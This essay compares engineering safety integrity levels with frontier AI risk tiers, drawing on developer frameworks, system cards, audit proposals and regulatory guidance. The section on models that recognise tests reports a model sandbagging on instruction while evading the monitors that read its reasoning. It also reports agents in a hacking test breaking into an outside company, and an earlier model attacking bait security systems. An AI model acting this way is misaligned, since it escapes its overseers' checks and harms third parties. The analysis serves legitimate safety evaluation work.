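Integrity levels combine several features of a hazard. AI tiers depend mainly on the model's capability, and the other features come in indirectly or later:

| Input | In integrity levels | In AI tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Analysts rate it for each hazard | Mostly fixed in advance, because the frameworks cover only catastrophes |
| Exposure | Analysts rate how often people are in danger | Developers usually consider who has access when they choose safeguards |
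| Chance of avoiding the harm | Analysts rate it for each hazard | OpenAI considers it when it decides which capabilities to track |
| Likelihood | Analysts rate or calculate it | Partly implied by the type of attacker, such as a novice or an expert |

Capability is partly a proxy for severity, since a more capable model can usually do more damage, but it also affects likelihood. A model rated High in biology mainly increases the number of people who could carry out a known kind of attack, while one rated Critical could enable a new kind that kills millions. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels also describe what a model can do.

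Some invented numbers, used as in LOPA, show what this leaves out. Suppose that ten people a year use a model to try to build a weapon, and that its help raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Without safeguards, the model adds this many attacks:

*10 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.009 per year, or one in about 110 years*

If society tolerates one extra attack in 10,000 years, the safeguards may fail in at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.009 of these cases, or about one in 90, which corresponds to SIL 1. Restricting access to vetted laboratories doesn't change the model's tier, but if one such person a year still gets through, the safeguards may fail in up to one case in nine, which is a less strict requirement than SIL 1.

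Developers have two good reasons to leave access out of the rating. Nobody knows how many people would try to build such a weapon, whereas a company can at least test a model's capabilities. Access can also change overnight if the company releases the model more widely or someone steals it, while the model's capabilities stay the same. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail separately for each attacker. A *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, could defeat them for everyone who learns it, just as one stuck gauge can disable several alarms.

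Developers follow one important practice of safety engineers, which is to rate a hazard as though the proposed protection were absent. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold is an exception to the focus on capability because it applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore cross the threshold at an AI company where it helps train its successors, but not in an office where it only drafts letters. The software table in MIL-STD-882E similarly rates software by how much control people have given it.

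### Precautionary ratings in biology

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025. These safeguards protect mainly against people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons, and they include automatic filters on users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic has since described its difficulty in judging biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a large trial of practical laboratory work, but its results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. In cases like this, the company applies the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

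OpenAI similarly warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent with a High rating, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

More than a year later, OpenAI was still rating models High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, gives the results of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge:

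| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Answering questions that require hands-on experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

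OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer because a model that refuses may still be able to answer. Counted this way, Astra exceeds the threshold in three of the four tests, compared with two if refusals count as wrong. OpenAI is also considering retiring the last two tests in the table because they may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Astra exceeds the threshold in one of the two tests that would remain.

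A High rating is still reasonable. Astra's virology score is far above the threshold however refusals are counted. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions and reported 57.8 percent on its virology test. But the number of tests a model passes depends partly on scoring rules, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

The thresholds are also based on small groups of people. For three of the tests, OpenAI aimed for a score that only the best fifth of experts would beat, and it set these scores using groups of 36 virologists, 19 scientists and 12 scientists. In the group of 12, the threshold depends largely on the score of roughly the third-best person. The tests are also only indirect evidence, because a model can outscore experts on written questions without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. OpenAI acknowledges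 that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

Choosing a threshold for Critical is harder still. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction and design, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. For three of the tests, OpenAI set the threshold partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The card gives the thresholds but not the range of the experts' answers, so a reader can't tell whether they broadly agreed. Astra came closest on the fourth test, which measures how well a model predicts whether altered virus shells will package their genetic material. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI set on expert advice and describes as preliminary. If the experts had preferred 0.5, Astra would have exceeded the threshold.

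### Judging whether a model automates research

Research automation is even harder to measure, because it depends on how a whole organisation would work with the model. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the research threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

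Anthropic supplemented that judgement by publishing a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In effect, it did some of the work that the higher tier would have required without assigning that tier. This is a sensible response to a doubtful rating when the extra work is practical, because the safety of the decision no longer depends entirely on which tier the model belongs in.

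OpenAI relies more on test scores to answer the same question, but its rating also leaves room for disagreement. Astra scored 78 percent on a test built from real errors in the company's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that this is below its indicative threshold and rates Astra below High in self-improvement. It describes a High model as comparable to a very good mid-career engineer who assists every researcher. Some managers would probably say that an assistant who can fix most such errors already fits that description, while others would point out that fixing errors is only part of an engineer's job.

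### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings rose quickly. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. By December, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach a High rating. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

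That summer, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, although Astra was not involved in the incident.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

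These two statements reflect different standards of proof. Under the first, a model goes up a tier unless the evidence shows it is below the threshold, while under the second it goes up only if the evidence shows it is above. The framework does not specify which standard applies. In August, OpenAI acted on the first and then kept testing until it could meet the second, which seems the right order.

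#### The evidence for the rating

A model can reach Critical if it finds *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and turns them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI used standard tests and long trials that its own experts supervised.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. OpenAI suspects the score is too high because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) during the test.

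In the supervised trials, the experts could watch Astra but not give it ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

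OpenAI's experts and Irregular therefore reached different results on the point that the threshold depends on. OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 copies working together, whereas Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. Success under favourable conditions is better evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve, so OpenAI's result should probably count for more.

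The wording still leaves room for doubt, because a browser and an operating system are only two targets and the threshold requires "many". A second panel could conclude from the same evidence that Astra was close to Critical but not there yet. Another could reply that a model able to break into both targets within two days would probably succeed against others.

#### What followed

OpenAI's framework lists the security practices required for a High model but has no equivalent list for a Critical one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it rated Astra using the April 2025 thresholds.

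Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, the company paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and restarted it on 28 August, after setting new requirements.

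Whether this was enough depends on whether those requirements count as the missing Critical standard. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently for release. But it took only four weeks both to decide what a Critical model needed and to declare that Astra had it, so outsiders had no requirement written beforehand to compare the result with. For a safety function rated SIL 3, by contrast, the standard specifies the permitted failure rate before anyone starts to build.

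The rating still had real effects. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, not just its training and testing. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and reported long delays to research.

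OpenAI has since moved towards requirements that apply at each stage of a model's life. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups safeguards by whether a model is in research, in use inside the company or available to the public. A tier assigned just before release comes too late to control what a model does in training.

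### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a valve, an AI model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, which can distort its rating in two ways. A model that deliberately underperforms on a capability test (*sandbagging*) may end up in too low a tier. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test may make its safeguards look better than they are.

OpenAI has evidence that sandbagging could go unnoticed. When its researchers told Astra to underperform without getting caught, the model managed to evade the systems that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it hides poor performance without being told to.

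After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested its models' behaviour by giving them very hard hacking tasks and leaving nearby security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but six days after its release OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures does not show the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should interpret the results in light of signs that it recognises tests.

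More tests may not help if a model can tell tests from real use, because this breaks Ladkin and Littlewood's rule that test inputs must match those in later use. For capability tests, OpenAI's framework calls for methods that overcome sandbagging or for a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. A cautious estimate protects against a rating that is too low but makes it harder to rule out any tier.

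### Whether a second panel would agree

A high tier has serious consequences, so it matters whether another competent panel would assign the same one. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy requires a second panel to rate the same evidence without seeing the first panel's answer. Anthropic's outside reviewers receive the company's finished Risk Report and comment on its reasoning, so they start from the company's conclusion. OpenAI's card gives the test results from Irregular and SecureBio but not the tier either would have chosen.

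A direct test would be fairly simple. A developer could give the evidence on several models to five or six independent panels and ask each to assign tiers without consulting the others. The models should include some well below the threshold, some close to it and some well above it. If every model were an obvious case, the panels would agree easily, and the result would reveal little about their agreement on borderline cases. Researchers could then calculate a kappa, as for the machinery ratings. The same design would work for the risk classes in the European Union's AI Act.

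Agreement could be better or worse than in the Nordic experiment, where two assessors of the same machine chose the same level only a third of the time. AI panels would have hundreds of pages of evidence instead of a short description, and only two or three tiers to choose from. But they would also have to interpret phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems" and imagine attacks that nobody has carried out, while the machinery assessors worked with a fixed table and familiar kinds of accident.

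The panels' reasons would also show whether the developer needs to define words such as "many" more clearly or run more tests, for instance on a power station's control systems.

### The case for and against precautionary ratings

The main argument for rating a model up when in doubt is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that a model has passed the threshold with probability *p*, that unnecessary safeguards would cost *c*, and that leaving out necessary ones would cause an expected loss of *L*. If the safeguards would prevent this loss, the company should apply them when:

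*p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c ÷ (c + L)*

If the loss would be 99 times the cost of a precaution, a probability above 1 percent is enough to justify the precaution. For harms that could kill thousands of people, the loss may be larger still. Developers also have reason to believe that their tests miss some of a model's capabilities. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to get results from it. Waiting for firm evidence can be futile, since new models appear before the laboratory trials are finished.

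Taking precautions has also proved practical. Anthropic reports that it implemented the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and that it developed better filters because it had to comply. Other companies have since adopted similar filters for biology.

One objection to precautionary ratings is that they persuade nobody else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act. The company admits that its uncertainty made for a weak case instead. A company that cannot show its model is safe has good reason to protect it, but a government that is reluctant to regulate can easily dismiss that reason.

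Precautionary ratings can also stop distinguishing between models. If developers can't rule out High for any new model, they will rate every new model High, and the tier will only show that a model is new. Similarly, most of the fuel depot studies recommended SIL 2 even though their calculations were very different.

Unnecessary safeguards can also do harm. Security staff often build a harmless demonstration of an attack to find out whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks under its normal safeguards and 92 percent for approved users of the Daybreak Blue programme. Defenders outside the programme therefore lose much of the model's help, while attackers may have other tools. This loss belongs in the formula's *c*, along with the cost of computing and staff.

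These objections show that "cannot rule out" is too vague as a rule, though the case for precaution still stands. Nobody can rule anything out completely, so the phrase implies some probability that the company considers too high, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published that probability. A developer could at least record whether a rating is established or precautionary, and which result would change it. OpenAI partly does this for biology by naming laboratory studies as evidence that could lower Astra's rating.

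The argument is also harder to act on at higher tiers. When a rating is in doubt at ASL-3 or High, acting on it means adding filters and security controls, which the companies can afford. At Critical, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development, and Anthropic found that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards Anthropic had planned for its highest levels. A company therefore has more to gain at these tiers than at lower ones from deciding that a borderline model has not reached the tier, or from rewriting the tier.

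## How much evidence each AI tier should require

After placing a model in a tier, a developer still has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Safety standards set how much proof is needed by listing the work required at each integrity level. Frontier AI has no such list, though several proposals would fill part of the gap. The most detailed one grades how closely outsiders examine a developer.

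### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. An audit can be brief or exhaustive, so they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how confident the auditor is in the conclusions:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
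|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Systems with all safeguards removed, samples of training logs, incident records, staff from several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
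| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

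At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that they had reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. This second finding also covers the company's conduct. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a company's public chatbot could pass an AAL-1 audit while its staff use a stronger model with fewer safeguards.

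The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the company. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the audit team. AAL-3 auditors may examine anything, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical outsider would still not rely on this level when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control verification and should work even against a well-funded company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

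Safety standards mostly guard against mistakes. They may require an independent assessor for a petrol tank's automatic shutoff, but they don't require inspectors to look for a second tank that the owner has hidden. A training run is far easier to hide than a tank, and competition gives AI developers a reason to hide one.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 at the earliest. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000,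 an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

### From the hazard to the audit

An AAL describes confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the severity of the hazard. An AAL-2 audit might cover a model that can barely help an attacker or one with Critical cyber capability, so someone still has to decide what AAL each hazard requires.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher assurance level when a mistaken audit would do more harm or when the company has strong incentives to cut corners. Apart from two recommendations, they deliberately leave open which level applies to which AI systems. Those recommendations depend on how advanced the developer is, which is an imperfect proxy for the hazard. Suppose one company builds a model with Critical cyber capability and a second company matches it nine months later. If the leading developers have more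 advanced models by then, the second company may need only an AAL-1 audit, although its model is just as dangerous as the first one was.

A simple alternative would be to require AAL-2 for every model rated High and AAL-3 for every model rated Critical. This would tie the audit to the hazard, but the rule would need to specify what happens when nobody can yet produce the required evidence. OpenAI released a model rated Critical in September 2026, before AAL-3 audits were expected to be feasible, so under this rule it would have had to wait or obtain an exemption. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it found that it might be unable to implement the safeguards planned for its highest levels. For software, MIL-STD-882E requires that the risk be recorded as high in such cases and that a named official decide whether to accept it.

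Illinois SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law with this requirement.

An annual duty is easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether an audit took place. But how much the audit reveals depends on its depth, and either a three-week AAL-1 audit or a six-month AAL-2 audit could take place every year. Brundage and colleagues think annual or half-yearly checks suit things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. They also want reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of how models behave in use. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability, and a yearly audit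 could easily miss an episode that short until it was over.

To deal with this, Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate name the model version, safeguards and form of release it covers, and lapse when any of these changes materially. They also want to stop auditors from depending on the companies they audit. Other industries have had recurring problems when companies choose their own auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

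### How sure a decision-maker has to be

An audit level describes how thoroughly someone examined a model, but the person who approves the model also needs to know how confident to be before approving it. A typical safety case for AI ends in a claim such as "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", which nobody can establish with certainty. Barrett and colleagues argue that the required confidence should rise with the system's criticality. For a low-risk system, less confidence may be acceptable, so the developer can stop collecting evidence sooner.

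They give no formula for this, but the reasoning behind precautionary ratings supplies one. Suppose that deployment brings a gain *B* if the safety claim is true and a loss *L* if it is false. Deployment is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the claim is true satisfies:

*p × B > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (B + L)*

The decision-maker needs to be more than 95 percent sure if the loss would be 19 times the gain, and more than 99.9 percent sure if it would be 999 times the gain. A hospital that uses a model for meeting minutes can accept considerable doubt, while a developer whose model might help kill thousands of people can accept very little.

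Confidence in a claim is separate from any probability within the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare a safety case to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sunshine, and such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95 percent describes the forecaster's reliability, not the weather. A developer can therefore make a bold claim with little confidence, such as that a model poses no cyber risk, or a modest claim with greater confidence, such as that the chance of more than a billion dollars in damage is below 1 percent.

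#### Seven small doubts

Barrett and colleagues tested whether they could quantify such confidence by applying Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, to a fragment of a hypothetical case. The fragment's claim is that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This involves three steps: monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. Each step needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. A further assumption is that the steps follow one another without delay, which brings the total to seven components, all of which must hold.

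If the doubts are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the seven individual confidence values. Barrett and colleagues used illustrative values, including 0.6 for the evidence on monitoring, 0.9 for revising the safety case and 0.8 for the shutdown, and the product was about 0.2. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts added up to more than 1, so this method gave no confidence.

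Each component must be very secure before the whole argument is even fairly secure. For equal components, the two methods require:

*product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.993*

*sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.993*

Seven components at 99.3 percent each give 95 percent overall. To reach 99.9 percent, each would need about 99.986 percent, and a complete safety case has far more than seven components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such figures, especially for judgements about future events.

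Supporting a claim with two separate arguments instead of one might help. If each argument gives 90 percent confidence in the claim, and the doubts about them are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1 percent. But the arguments may share an assumption. If both assume that the model did its best on capability tests, deliberate underperformance by the model would undermine both.

Many specialists distrust numerical confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and only one positively. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, attach little significance to the absolute results and recommend using the numbers only for comparisons. A regulator could not simply require "99 percent confidence" for a tier, because two teams could calculate very different figures from the same evidence.

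The comparisons are still useful. In the example, raising the confidence in the monitoring evidence from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the total from 0.2 to 0.3, while removing all doubt about revising the safety case would raise it only to about 0.22. The company should therefore work on its monitoring first, even if the total of 0.2 is badly wrong.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the estimates reproducible by having language models act as an expert panel. A reviewer can see how each number was produced, which isn't possible with an expert's unexplained guess. But similar models may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the number is right. Barrett and colleagues' recommendation that outsiders look for flaws in the safety case seems more valuable, because an outsider can question an assumption common to the whole panel.

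Under ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft, two companies whose systems have the same level know that they have to do similar work. Frontier AI has no equivalent. Barrett and colleagues know of no standard guidelines even for choosing a method of assessing confidence, and they recommend writing some.

### What AI could take from integrity levels

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the long-standing reservations about SILs but see promise in equivalent standards for frontier AI. They would like a standard for each hazard that a developer's levels cover, instead of one company-wide label. A standard for biological misuse might specify how often safety filters may fail, who must test them and how. Developers could then derive requirements for their own systems from the standard. Each developer now has to invent these requirements itself, which Feakins and colleagues consider one of the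 most significant challenges for AI safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues also want evidence from the whole life of a system. Manufacturers test aircraft engines by firing birds into them, but an engine is safe mainly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. The researchers object that many AI safety cases cover only the finished model and base the claim that it is safe on nobody having found a problem.

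For chemical and biological weapons, their alternative starts with the training data, which contains some dangerous information that nobody can remove completely. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds another safeguard, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. At each step, the developer records what it did and why. An auditor who reads this record can ask why the developer kept particular documents in the training data, which a test of the finished model would not reveal.

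Feakins and colleagues criticise turning safety-case arguments into hard rules, because such arguments need to stay flexible, but they also want standards that would make requirements more uniform. An AI standard could make requirements more uniform and still allow flexibility by following DO-178C, which specifies what a developer must show but leaves the method open. For example, it could require developers to show that their capability tests overcome deliberate underperformance, without prescribing how.

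Their treatment of the most extreme risks is less convincing. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite, and they conclude that risk assessment has to be rigorous and specific to the context. They try to ease the problem with the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an owner may stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm were infinite, no precaution could cost too much. The principle is usable only after someone puts a finite value on the harm, and reasonable people would choose very different values.

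### FDA's framework for drug decisions

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration, starts from a particular use of AI, whereas the proposals so far start from the developer or the model. It covers companies that use AI to produce information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It excludes drug discovery and any office work, such as drafting a submission, that doesn't affect patients or the reliability of a study.

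A company goes through seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the *context of use*, which is the model's exact role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk of using the model in this role.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output deserves trust.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

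The company commits to a plan before it sees the results because, if it chose its tests afterwards, it could pick the ones the model had passed.

The risk in step 3 depends on *model influence*, which is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. For example, a company might use a model to sort reports of side effects from a drug already on sale. The model's influence is low if staff read every report and the model only sets the order, but high if nobody reads the reports it sets aside. The consequence depends on what the company might overlook, from a mild rash to fatal liver failure.

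The evidence then has to be "commensurate with the AI model risk". This applies to the strictness of the tests, the performance required to pass them, the amount of documentation, the measures to limit risk and the level of oversight. A model that only sets the reading order might need a short description and a modest test. A model that can discard reports of possible liver failure would need strict limits on how many it may miss, and evidence that the test reports resemble real ones.

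Model influence resembles the degree of control in MIL-STD-882E's software table and has the same practical advantage, which is that a company can change it. If the evidence for the model is too weak, the company can have a person read a sample or all of the discarded reports, so that the decision depends less on the model. The framework can also give different results for different uses of the same model, which a capability tier cannot do.

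Both ratings still require judgement. Two reviewers could disagree about whether an employee who skims 300 reports a day is really checking the model. The first three steps also draw on ASME V&V40, an engineering standard written for physics-based models of medical devices. These models contain equations for a known mechanism, which gives engineers some reason to trust them in untested conditions. Engineers have much less reason to trust a language model in such conditions, so it may need more testing than a physics-based model with similar ratings.

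The framework is not binding. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and companies could use another approach that satisfies the law. In mid-2026, Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed the guidance as awaiting finalisation, and FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that FDA's drug centre updated its list of 85 planned guidance documents that July. The additions include one on assuring AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. The timetable is uncertain because the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The acting commissioner has said that AI remains a top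 priority.

### Khlaaf's objections

All these proposals borrow from engineering, and Khlaaf argues that much of this borrowing is mistaken. Some AI researchers have adopted failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each can fail, and the effects. The method suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates engineers have measured. AI failures are systematic, meaning they come from how people designed and trained the system. A list of parts also misses accidents in which every part works as intended but the combination is dangerous.

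Ordinary software has systematic failures too, and safety standards respond by requiring more rigorous development at higher SILs. Khlaaf sees two obstacles to doing the same for AI. AI failures are so new and varied that nobody can quantify them well, which makes it hard to set a tolerable risk for each hazard. And many of the techniques that build confidence in software, such as formal proof, comprehensive testing and automatic code analysis, do not carry over to trained models. Much of what a regulator would require at SIL 3 would therefore be unavailable for a language model.

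She would still apply those methods to the ordinary software around a model. In one of her examples, a calculation in a self-driving car produces a value that is not a number. That value reaches the code that sets the speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control. Conventional checks can find such a fault, though they are little help in judging how well the car recognises pedestrians.

Her objection to measuring random failures is right about causes but goes too far if it means that an AI system cannot have a failure rate. Suppose that a hospital's model recommends a dangerous dose whenever a patient's record gives weight in pounds. The fault is systematic, because the same record produces the same error every time. But if one record in 500 uses pounds, the model fails on one patient in 500. Ladkin and Littlewood's calculations for conventional software also treat the fault as fixed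 and the arrival of the inputs that trigger it as unpredictable.

The failure rate depends on both the model and its setting. In a hospital that records every weight in pounds, the same model would fail on every patient. Khlaaf's other objection, that a general-purpose model has no defined operating conditions, is therefore more serious. An automated car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. Developers of general-purpose models often test general properties without defining operating conditions, so nobody can say which failure rate the results predict.

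Khlaaf's remedy, the operational design domain, describes a system's operating conditions under five headings: the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors would then work through the combinations, which can expose hazards that a general test would miss. For instance, a skin cancer detection program trained on too few pictures of dark skin may miss cancers in patients with dark skin even though its average score is high.

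The method is laborious if assessors follow it literally. Khlaaf's lists contain 8 main roles, 19 characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which makes 1,064 combinations for one application before anyone considers the routes to harm. Most would be irrelevant to any given product, but assessors have to decide which ones, and different teams would probably decide differently. Her framework also supplies no likelihoods, so it helps teams find hazards more than it helps them agree on a rating.

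### Whether a deployment can have operating conditions

A hospital could reply that it will use a general-purpose model only for a narrow task. It can keep to one version of the model and limit its use to adult inpatients, forty common drugs and records in standard units. It can then select past cases that represent its patients and have specialists check the model's recommendations for dangerous errors. By the formula for testing conventional software, 300 cases without a dangerous error would support, with 95 percent confidence, a dangerous error rate below 1 in 100, and 3,000 such cases would support a rate below 1 in 1,000.

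This reply works for many modest uses. It follows Khlaaf's own recommendation to assess each application separately, and the FDA's "context of use" rests on the same idea. The hospital needs evidence about the cases the model will receive, not about its performance on legal questions or poetry, and it can collect that evidence without understanding how the model works inside.

The conditions protect patients only if something enforces them. A driving system can stay off in snow, but a chat window accepts any question a doctor types, including one about a child. The hospital therefore needs ordinary software that rejects children's records and unlisted drugs before they reach the model. It also needs control over updates, because if the supplier replaces the model, the 3,000 cases are evidence about a different product. The new model needs its own tests, just as a program does after a repair.

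Barrett and colleagues call uncertainty about conditions outside anyone's control *contextual doubt*. They suggest monitoring a system after deployment to see whether the assumptions in its safety case still hold. The hospital could track how often doctors reject the model's advice and investigate any sudden change. Monitoring is weaker against harms nobody has imagined, because staff don't know what to look for.

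Tests on representative cases measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, so they are not enough when people want the model to cause harm. An attacker chooses the input, so a flaw that appears in one ordinary request in a million may appear every time for someone who knows the right wording. Refusing 3,000 typical requests therefore does not show that a public model is unable to help build a weapon. If the developer restricts access to vetted laboratories, its safety claim has to cover fewer conditions, but it still has to show that it can keep everyone else out.

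The hospital and the developer therefore need different evidence, and neither kind can replace the other. The hospital's 3,000 cases would not show that the developer had hidden a training run or ignored its own release procedure. An auditor who spent months at the developer's offices might not learn that one of the hospital's wards still weighs patients in pounds.

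## A procedure for assigning a level to an AI deployment

A hospital that wants an AI agent to edit medication orders could rate that use much as engineers rate a petrol tank, if it guards against the errors that spoiled many of the engineers' ratings. The procedure below is an illustration that uses an invented hospital and invented figures. It is not a standard, and nobody has tested whether it makes assessors agree.

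1. Fix who will use the system, what it may do and where it must stop.
2. List the hazards.
3. Rate each hazard for its consequence, exposure, the system's authority to act, and the chance that a person catches an error.
4. Have a second team list and rate the hazards without seeing the first team's work.
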